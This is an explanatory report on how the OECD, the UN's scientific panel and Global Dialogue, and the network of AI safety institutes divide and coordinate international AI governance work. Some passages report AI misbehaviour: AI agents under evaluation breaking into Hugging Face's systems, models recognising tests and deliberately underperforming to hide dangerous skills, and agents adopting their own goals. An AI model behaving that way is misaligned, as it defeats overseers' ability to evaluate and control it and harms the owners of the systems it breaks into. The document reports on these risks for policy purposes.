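# Coordination between the OECD and the United Nations on AI governance, and what the network of AI safety institutes could add

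## What the OECD, the UN and the AI safety institutes each do

International AI governance is the work governments do together on artificial intelligence (AI), from agreeing on terms and principles to testing the technology. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris with 38 member countries, writes non-binding principles and definitions and collects data on national policies. In 2025, the United Nations (UN), to which almost every state belongs, created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on AI governance. AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The first was set up in 2023, and nine countries and the European Union now compare methods through a network.

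None of these arrangements can bind a government or a company. Their work takes effect when, for example, a legislature copies a definition or a ministry acts on a test result. Because their memberships and some of their subjects overlap, governments have begun to ask which of them should do what.

### The OECD: principles, a definition and data

Governments use the OECD, founded in 1961, to compare policies and agree on common standards. Its members range from Chile and Türkiye to Japan and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its work. The OECD began working on AI in 2016. In 2018 it brought together more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times and worked out the substance of a text. The OECD Council, where all members sit, adopted it in May 2019 as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*,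 the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

The OECD's AI Recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force, and the countries behind it are expected to do their best to carry it out. A Decision of the OECD Council, by contrast, legally binds every member that did not abstain. Oversight of the Recommendation consists of reporting. An OECD committee must report to the Council on how countries are implementing it within five years of its latest revision and at least every ten years after that.

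Countries outside the OECD may also adhere. In a progress report to the Council, the OECD (2024) listed eight that had done so by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025. Sources differ slightly on the current total. An OECD overview page gives 47 adherents, but *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (Saudi Gazette, 2025) counts Saudi Arabia among ten non-members, which with the 38 members would make 48. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes non-adherents such as China, India and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

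The Recommendation has two halves of five points each, together called the OECD AI Principles. The first half is for everyone who builds, deploys or operates AI. They should aim for outcomes that benefit people and the planet. They should also respect the rule of law, human rights, fairness and privacy, and keep humans able to oversee their systems. For transparency, they should make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system and give anyone harmed by its output enough information to challenge it. Systems should be robust, secure and safe, and people should be able to override, repair or retire any that risk causing undue harm. For accountability, organisations should keep their data and decisions traceable and manage risk at every stage of a system's life.

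Under the other half of the Principles, governments should invest in research, build up shared data and computing infrastructure, shape a policy environment in which rules work across borders, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible and useful" recur throughout, so each country can largely decide for itself what counts as carrying out the Principles. Members revised the text in May 2024, largely because of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video). The revision extended the text to cover disinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, and environmental sustainability.

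The Recommendation also defines an AI system, and legislators elsewhere have written this definition into binding law. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input ...". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

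Most of that wording dates from November 2023, and the OECD explained each change in a post on the update. The older definition referred to "human-defined" objectives, which fits a program whose goal somebody wrote down. But a large language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human feedback. No programmer ever states them, so the new definition says "explicit or implicit" objectives. The verb "infers" covers, for example, an image-recognition program passing the pixels of a picture through a neural network to compute a label for the object in it. Members added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. They also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones because virtual environments are real too, in that an AI system can act in them and receive signals back.

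Legislators had practical reasons to adopt the definition. A law on AI needs a definition before almost anything else, because it determines which products the law covers. If two jurisdictions define AI differently, a company has to work out twice whether its product counts as AI. A common definition also helps with interoperability, meaning that a document or test made for one country's rules can be used under another's. OECD members pushed the new definition through ahead of the wider review of the Principles, partly so that the rules the European Union and Japan were working on in 2023 could match it.

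The plan largely worked in Europe. The EU's AI Act, a binding law, adopted the updated definition with small wording changes, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, used it in its convention on AI. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, drew on a related OECD scheme for classifying AI systems when it wrote its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The OECD also lists the UN among the definition's users but does not name the documents that use it.

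The OECD has built a large collection of data around the Recommendation. Its online AI Policy Observatory opened in 2020, and officials in each participating country report new policies in a survey twice a year. The database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024. Two years later, in a submission to the UN, the OECD (2026) reported more than 2,200 initiatives from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations. The submission also describes a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools and methods for making AI trustworthy, and a common format for reporting AI incidents. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could have led to harm. It uses language models to identify both in news reports from around the world.

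The OECD also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire in which AI developers voluntarily report how they manage risk. It hosts the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments and experts that joined its AI work in 2024. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a country that wants to join must adhere to the Recommendation and pay EUR 20,000 a year.

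### The United Nations: a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue

The UN has 193 member states, far more than the OECD, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. The two organizations have had an agreement to work together on AI since 2024. The UN's present role in AI began with an advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the group proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Member states included both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, their September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and then spent most of a year negotiating the details.

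The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN Panel) and the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance (the Global Dialogue). Neither covers military uses of AI.

The UN Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. Guterres then proposed 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN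 General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* gives the vote as 117 in favour and two against. The members' three-year term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington.

The resolution limited Guterres's choice of members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The list had to balance regions and sexes and include people from countries at different levels of technological development. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their judgement, and members must keep disclosing them. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* adds that the position is unpaid.

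The UN's *Panel Members* page lists 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Members often work outside their home countries. The member from Senegal teaches at Princeton, the member from Iran at Carnegie Mellon, and the member from Egypt at ETH Zürich. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce). The panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

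The Panel's main duty is to produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It could report, for instance, that a common safeguard fails under certain conditions, but it may not tell governments to require a better one. The UN General Assembly asked the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research, and gave it no laboratory and no power to demand information from companies. The Panel may also publish shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need, and its co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year.

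Neither governments nor the UN approve what the Panel writes. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments help to frame the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, and an assessment takes six to seven years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* makes this comparison. Its author, Tony Oweke, negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. According to Oweke, the bloc wanted governments to have some say over the Panel's administration and more influence over who sat on it, but richer countries refused any such channel of influence. Both sides agreed on protecting the Panel from large technology companies.

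Oweke writes that states also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance because those agencies compete with one another for mandates and donors. The secretariat therefore supports the scientific work but does not direct it. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel's work, so they left the resolution vague and did not settle how the Panel would arrive at its rules of procedure.

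The Panel has published twice so far. Its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains, from the science of AI and its economic effects to security, human rights, child safety and the management of AI systems (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The OECD (2026) notes on its website that the report draws on several OECD products, including the policy observatory and the incident monitor.

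The first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives an idea of how far a non-prescriptive body can go. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals. It also reviewed safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity that might help.

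The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of at most two days, held alongside an existing UN conference and alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments attend together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The programme consists of a plenary with a segment for ministers and other senior officials, a presentation of the Panel's report, and discussions by theme. The UN General Assembly named seven themes: safe and trustworthy AI; gaps in capacity; the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI; interoperability; human rights; transparency and human oversight; and open software, data and models. The theme on gaps in capacity covers capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

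The Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules. Its regular product is a summary by two co-chairs. The President of the General Assembly appoints them, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs for the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, were ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* site. States do not have to negotiate the summary's wording because the co-chairs issue it as their own.

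The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The resolution gives neither body its own budget. The UN must support both from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be public.

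UNESCO and the ITU also work on AI. UNESCO issued a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021 and assesses how ready individual countries are for the technology. Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* mentions UNESCO's assessment of Saudi Arabia, published in December 2024. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, organises the yearly AI for Good summit, and the first Global Dialogue met alongside it. The ITU also publishes surveys of the field, such as *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

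### The AI safety institutes and their network

AI safety institutes work directly on AI models, while the OECD and the UN Panel work mainly from documents, data and published research. The UK's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff study what advanced AI can do, develop and test ways to reduce the risks, and work with AI developers and other governments. Much of their work is on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time.

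An institute's basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a company's computers. The evaluator first fixes the purpose of the test, which might be to find the most the model can do with a skilled user or what an ordinary user would get out of it. To find the most it can do, the evaluator tries to draw out the model's best performance by rewording the instructions, adjusting settings and supplying software tools, which specialists call elicitation. The evaluator then sets the model tasks, perhaps a series of intrusions into a simulated network, and scores them against fixed criteria. Reading the transcripts helps show whether a failure came from the model or from a fault in the test. The final report gives the result with an estimate of its uncertainty.

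Most of these steps reflect points the network's members say they agree on, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members also hold that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, and that officials without technical training should be able to understand its main findings. They want evaluators to consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one language may work less well in another.

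The British institute recently compared the hacking skills of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay under their developers' control. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the trend holds, a government worried about a skill in today's best closed models can estimate how soon open models will have the same skill.

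The institutes' network grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It began work that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 it had the same ten members as at the start: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seven of them are also members of the OECD, and the EU takes part in the OECD's work. Kenya and Singapore are not OECD members. The network's members exchange methods and have run joint tests of AI models.

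In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described the change as a move towards comparable scientific methods and away from a narrower interest in institutional safety frameworks. The British government offered no political explanation, but the UK and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier in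 2025.

The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The document is intended for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, make the results of different evaluations comparable, approach elicitation, and log and debug the tests. The guidance builds on an earlier publication by NIST.

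Some questions remain open among the members, and three institutes have published their own answers. Singapore's institute discussed the difference between testing a model and testing a whole AI system, which includes the software and setting in which people use the model, and recommended realistic test environments. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon, attack a network or get around a model's safeguards. To make good use of limited time and computing power, France's advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The network plans further guidance, particularly on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

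The table compares the bodies. There is no overall staff or budget figure to report for the OECD's AI work or for the institutes' network.

| Body | Members | Legal force | Main output | Staff or budget | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 countries; the EU takes part; at least 47 adherents to the OECD AI Principles | None; a political commitment | OECD AI Principles, definition of an AI system, policy database, incident monitor | New GPAI members pay EUR 20,000 a year | No testing role; uses public data and voluntary reports |
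| UN Panel | 40 experts from 37 countries, in a personal capacity | None; may not prescribe policy | Annual report and thematic briefs | Unpaid members; UN secretariat from existing resources; voluntary contributions | No right of access; synthesises existing research |
| Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | None; may not regulate or enforce | Co-chairs' summary of each session | Existing UN resources; voluntary contributions | None |
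| Institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU | None as a network; members keep any powers they hold at home | Shared guidance on evaluations | The UK coordinates | Depends on each institute's agreements with developers |

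## What the OECD and the UN have done together since 2024

Before September 2024, OECD and UN officials were already meeting every few months through a group called GlobalPolicy.AI to share information and look for joint projects. The group also included UNESCO, the World Bank, the Council of Europe and three other bodies. In September 2024 the OECD and the UN formally agreed to work together more closely on AI, focusing on regular assessments of its risks and opportunities. Since then the OECD has sent the UN advice and the UN Panel has cited OECD publications, but the OECD's list of its contributions to UN work on AI includes no joint assessment.

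### The OECD's offer of March 2024

The UN's advisory group on AI first published *Governing AI for Humanity* as an interim report and invited comments until the end of March 2024. The report listed 15 functions that international AI governance might need, from reviewing national policies to verifying that AI systems comply with international law. In its reply, the OECD (2024) reproduced the list and added a column describing its own work, with an entry for every function.

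In several rows, the UN group proposed work the OECD already did. The group wanted a public review of AI policies at least every six months. The OECD was already surveying officials at that interval for its policy database and publishing a yearly review. The group also wanted a report on risks that cross borders, and the OECD had set up an expert group on AI futures in 2023 to look for such risks. Many governments would have had to provide the same information twice if the UN had started its own policy survey. The OECD argued that building on its database would spare them the effort.

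Other rows matched only loosely. By "risk classification", the UN group meant rating existing and upcoming AI models on a scale from "untenable" to low or no risk. The OECD cited its scheme for classifying AI systems, which might help define those levels but does not test or rate individual models. For joint research that would benefit people without access to AI, it mostly listed its own publications. For an emergency response capacity, including off-switches, it could cite only an expert group that was exploring possible solutions. Even the policy database covered far fewer countries than the UN has members. The submission therefore shows a real danger of duplication in definitions, policy tracking and analysis, but much less in the harder tasks of testing, verification and emergency response. The OECD also had an interest in showing that it was already doing the work the UN group proposed.

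The OECD attached a possible joint action to nine of the 15 functions. It suggested extending the policy database, which it ran with the European Commission, to all UN members, and perhaps adding the UN's name to the two already on it. It said a UN official could join its group on AI futures. It also proposed working with the UN to hold workshops on classifying risk, advise governments on policy, and build a second version of its incident monitor.

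These offers reflected a rough division of labour. The OECD credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in capacity-building, using AI for social benefit and human rights law. It described itself as a forum for expert analysis and sharing good practice, working with business. It also noted that evaluation and verification seemed to be missing from the UN group's diagram of AI governance. The first AI safety institutes had just begun that kind of work.

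### The agreement of September 2024 and its results

The two organisations announced their "enhanced collaboration" on 22 September 2024, alongside the UN's Summit of the Future in New York. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, and Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, a deputy secretary-general of the OECD, spoke for them. According to the United Nations' *UN and OECD announce next steps in collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the work would focus on "regular science and evidence-based AI risk and opportunity assessments". Gill said that the speed of AI development required policy bodies to work together more closely and "in real-time".

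The OECD issued nearly the same text. Both versions mention pooling networks, meetings and existing work. Neither gives a date, topic, budget or list of authors for a first assessment.

No joint assessment appears in the later documents where one would expect it. The OECD's page on its input to UN processes lists its submissions of March 2024 and April 2026 and the OECD resources that the UN Panel used. The 2026 submission does not mention the September 2024 announcement. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published an "evidence-based assessment of opportunities, risks and impacts", which is close to what the two organisations had promised to produce together. But all the staff it credits come from the UN system and were coordinated by Gill.

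A likely reason is that the UN had less need of a joint series with the OECD once it had its own scientific panel to produce regular assessments. The Global Digital Compact, which states adopted at the same summit, called for that new panel.

### The OECD's 2026 submission to the Global Dialogue

Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN asked governments and organisations what the meeting should achieve. The OECD replied on 30 April 2026, mainly by offering existing or forthcoming resources. Besides its definitions and databases, it offered recent studies of AI agents and open models, guidance for companies on checking their AI work for human rights risks, and a forthcoming AI Policy Toolkit. The toolkit will help governments compare their policies with the OECD AI Principles and choose what to do next. The OECD also pointed to the more than 500 specialists in GPAI's expert groups.

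The OECD asked three times that the Dialogue avoid duplicating existing work. It sees the Dialogue's value in bringing definitions, data and frameworks to a wider audience and in connecting efforts already under way. It also said it was essential that international organisations from outside the UN system take part. On this view, the UN would supply the audience and the OECD would supply much of the content. Many UN members may want a larger role for the Dialogue, since it is open to all of them.

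The OECD's offers had also become less collaborative. The 2024 proposals for a jointly branded database and a jointly built incident monitor do not reappear, and no new joint project replaces them. The format may partly explain this, since the UN's questionnaire limited answers to 300 words, whereas the 2024 table of functions lent itself to proposals. Still, little came of the earlier database offer, and in 2026 the database still covered fewer than half of the UN's members.

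The OECD's own plans could create duplication too. In 2024 it named capacity-building as a strength of the UN. Two years later it was preparing its toolkit with countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, for governments with different levels of capacity. UNESCO's readiness assessments address similar problems, and the OECD did not explain how the toolkit would fit with them.

### How the UN Panel wrote its preliminary report

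The UN Panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write its report. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it. Staff of the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing and answered to the Panel on substance. The rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as the ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office. Wider consultation with outside experts was to come afterwards.

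The report has 386 references, including journal articles, preprints, official publications, company documents and news stories. Parts of it show that it was written in a hurry. The reference list includes the same OECD volume on school results three times. In the summary, the Panel writes that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives a figure of roughly 60% for the United States, compared with 1940. These errors do not undermine the main findings, but they are a reason to treat the report as a first draft of the Panel's views. The United Nations (2026) promises the first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, that report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

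### What the Panel found

The Panel's central finding is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Policymakers therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which they can either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late to be useful.

Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The tests are also becoming less useful. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of them, sometimes because the answers were in the training data. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and could deliberately perform worse to hide a dangerous skill. AI agents are even harder to test, and the Panel sees no scientific guarantee that they will follow their instructions.

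The Panel also describes an industry concentrated in few places. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. About 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% in China. Most of the world's more than 7,000 languages have little or no AI support, which can have serious consequences. One translation system working in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about a patient's treatment.

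The Panel's main point about benefits is that they depend on how people use the technology. An AI tool has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because a care network was already there to treat those who needed it. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results on mathematics practice problems by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A version that gave hints and led students through the steps raised practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later performance.

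The Panel says that scientists cannot yet answer several large questions with confidence, including how AI affects employment. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel also could not say how much AI increases the risk of deliberately caused pandemics, or whether the many existing AI governance tools work in practice.

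In one passage on coordination, the Panel considers it critical that AI developers, states and scientists talk to one another in a structured way. It lists existing venues for this, including the AI summits, the OECD's partnership on AI and the institutes' network, and calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It suggests that a platform based at the UN would be "one promising option" alongside them, but gives little evidence for preferring the UN, except that every country could take part. Elsewhere, the Panel suggests that national and regional AI safety institutes could help countries build their own expertise.

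### How the Panel used the OECD's work

Eleven of the 386 references are to OECD publications or data, covering eight separate works. The Panel cites two papers on competition to support what it says about concentrated markets for chips, cloud computing and AI models, and a study of 23 countries to support its finding that few have a national strategy against disinformation. It cites two large OECD education surveys in its passages on teachers and schools. The other three works are a paper on which firms adopt AI, an index of countries' AI capacity, and the incident monitor, which the Panel mentions beside a similar tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

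The OECD gives a somewhat different list of four resources: the index, the incident monitor, the AI Policy Observatory and GPAI. The Observatory has no reference of its own, although the link for the incident monitor leads to the Observatory's website. GPAI appears only in the list of existing forums, where the Panel misnames it the "general purpose AI partnership".

The Panel does not discuss two of the OECD's best-known governance tools, the OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima reporting framework. It cites an MIT database for its count of more than 40 types of governance instrument, although the OECD had twice offered the UN its own collection of national policies. So far, the Panel has used the OECD mainly as a source of economic and educational research.

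The one important exception is the definition of an AI system. The Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that infer from inputs how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, actions or decisions", with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness. Apart from the word "actions", this is almost the same as the OECD's definition, though the Panel gives no source for it. The OECD had recommended its definition to the UN's advisory group in 2024.

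### Three streams of scientific assessment

The UN and the OECD are also both involved in a third project, which neither of them runs. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government, supported by 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a report on the science of advanced AI and its risks. Yoshua Bengio led the work. The UK government (2024) published an interim version in May 2024. Full editions of the report, now called the International AI Safety Report, followed in 2025 and 2026.

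More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), which covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel. Their role is only advisory, because the experts keep full control of the content. Even so, the report is the clearest case of the UN and the OECD taking part in the same scientific assessment, and it came about through a British initiative.

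The OECD has no single equivalent. Its staff, with help from expert groups, produce its assessments as separate papers, data sets and policy reviews.

| | OECD | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | OECD staff, with expert groups | 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio |
| Sponsors | OECD members; the European Commission shares the policy database | The UN, with contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Governments at the Bletchley summit, led by the UK |
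| Scope | Policies, economic and social effects, incidents, new technical developments | Opportunities, risks and impacts in seven domains, excluding military uses | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Timing | Papers throughout the year; policy survey twice a year | Yearly report, with thematic briefs as needed | Full editions in 2025 and 2026, with shorter updates |

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Balaraman Ravindran, the Panel's member from India, also helped write the safety report. People who work on both can carry knowledge from one to the other, and this plainly helped the Panel, which had only three months to write. The Panel cites the safety report for the evidence dilemma and for the warning that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill.

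This makes the two reports less independent than they look. When both warn that safety testing is falling behind, a government should not count that as two separate confirmations. The effect is smaller on subjects such as schools, farming and children's rights, where the Panel drew on many other sources and on members from other fields.

### The Carnegie proposal for dividing the work

A month before the UN and the OECD announced their agreement, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed a different arrangement in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, which drew on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and the University of Oxford. They argued that no single body could do everything governments want from a scientific assessment. Including every country slows the work. Covering every topic gives governments more to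 disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest information, much of which belongs to companies.

They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, and governments would help write it, as they do in the UN's climate panel. The process would be slow, but governments would be more likely to act on findings they had helped to agree on. A separate body would publish a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and independent scientists would control the text.

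Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for the second report and stressed that their ratings were only a first indication. They rated the OECD strong on competence but mixed on independence, resistance to political disputes and global inclusiveness. The network of institutes seemed well protected from political disputes because it was small and technical, but it included few countries, and the institutes were too new for a firm judgement of their competence. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, did well on independence and inclusiveness but had less reliable funding.

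UN member states instead chose a panel that resembles, in pace and independence, the report that the Carnegie group wanted to place outside the UN. The world now has two fairly quick reports by independent scientists but no process in which governments work through the evidence line by line. Pouget himself gave a good reason for haste in the OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*. The climate panel took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, while some people in the industry expected human-level AI within three years.

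The Carnegie group had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the discussion of AI's risks and still fail to persuade governments. The first concern has proved only partly correct. The Panel treats loss of control as a serious risk and devoted its first thematic brief to it, but the preliminary report has limited space for the subject because it also covers topics ranging from agriculture to AI toys. After one preliminary report, it is hard to judge whether governments will act on the findings.

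The group also suggested ways to link the two reports without letting delays or political disputes in one hold up the other. The UN could sign a memorandum formally requesting the independent report each year as an input to its own work. The two bodies could give each other observer status, hold joint events, or share advisers and staff. The group also suggested that AI safety institutes could act as trusted intermediaries, collecting confidential data from companies and removing or combining sensitive details before passing the data to scientists. The only such links that clearly exist today are the experts who work on both reports and the UN's nominee on the safety report's advisory panel.

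## The case for putting the UN at the centre

The Carnegie group gave the UN a limited role in a divided system, but Guterres, two researchers at New York University and a group of mostly Chinese experts have each argued for some version of a system led by the UN. Governments would agree there on common rules for AI, common ways of testing it and help for poorer countries. The OECD and the AI safety institutes would contribute to those decisions.

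### Why equal membership matters

The case for the UN starts with representation. Opening the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Guterres said that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced AI, while most nations have had no part in decisions that will shape their futures (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). At the Dialogue, he said, "every country has a seat at the table" for the first time. In Shanghai the same month, he said that technology of this importance "must be shaped by all of humanity" (UN News, 2026).

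In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) of New York University's Center on International Cooperation argue that only the UN can bring every government together with the companies that build AI and the people who live with its effects. Norway funded their paper. They concede that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards, but argue that rules written by small groups of countries will reflect the power of those few. They call the UN "the only arena where questions of sovereignty, equity, and safety can be addressed" together. A single arena also makes bargains possible, since a government asked to accept limits on powerful models might want access to computing power in return.

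In November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that an AI company should pay if its agents broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to shut off the company's models in an emergency (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). She said the ability to switch a model off should be "a condition of the sale". Barbados belongs to neither the OECD nor the institutes' network. Even if it did, a shared definition or a test result would not determine who owes whom after such an attack. Governments would have to negotiate that, and Barbados would want to take part.

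A third version of the case comes from China's side of the debate. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) was written for the World Internet Conference by a group from Chinese institutions, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities in several countries. It argues that no country can escape AI's risks or contain them by regulating alone. It also criticises export controls and "technological blockades", which in its view make cooperation harder without stopping AI from spreading. It therefore calls for a UN-centred system with clear responsibilities and enough authority to act. The report also describes favourably China's plan for an AI organisation of its own, so support for the UN does not rule out building alternatives to it.

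To show how urgent the problem is, Zeng and colleagues report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from the OECD's incident monitor, which relies on news reports, so some of the rise may reflect wider coverage. Their use here also shows that even people who want the UN at the centre depend on the OECD for data.

Giving states equal seats does not give them equal power. Camelli and de Mooij warn that small states may have to negotiate with firms whose technical advantages have given them political influence. Their case is most convincing for questions about who should benefit, who should pay and who may refuse. It is weaker for questions such as how to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, which a vote does little to answer.

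### What the High-level Advisory Body proposed in 2024

Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI made the first detailed proposals for a larger UN role. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' page on *Governing AI for Humanity*. They served in a personal capacity for a year from October 2023. The final report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point in it.

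The group made seven recommendations. The OECD lists them in its policy database and describes them as light mechanisms to complement existing work. Member states took up two almost as written and reduced or redirected most of the rest.

| Proposal | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess the evidence on AI regularly | States accepted it in the Global Digital Compact and appointed the UN Panel in February 2026 |
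| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together on AI governance | States accepted it and held the first session in July 2026 |
| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI, and find gaps | The Compact created no such body; states asked standards organisations to work together |
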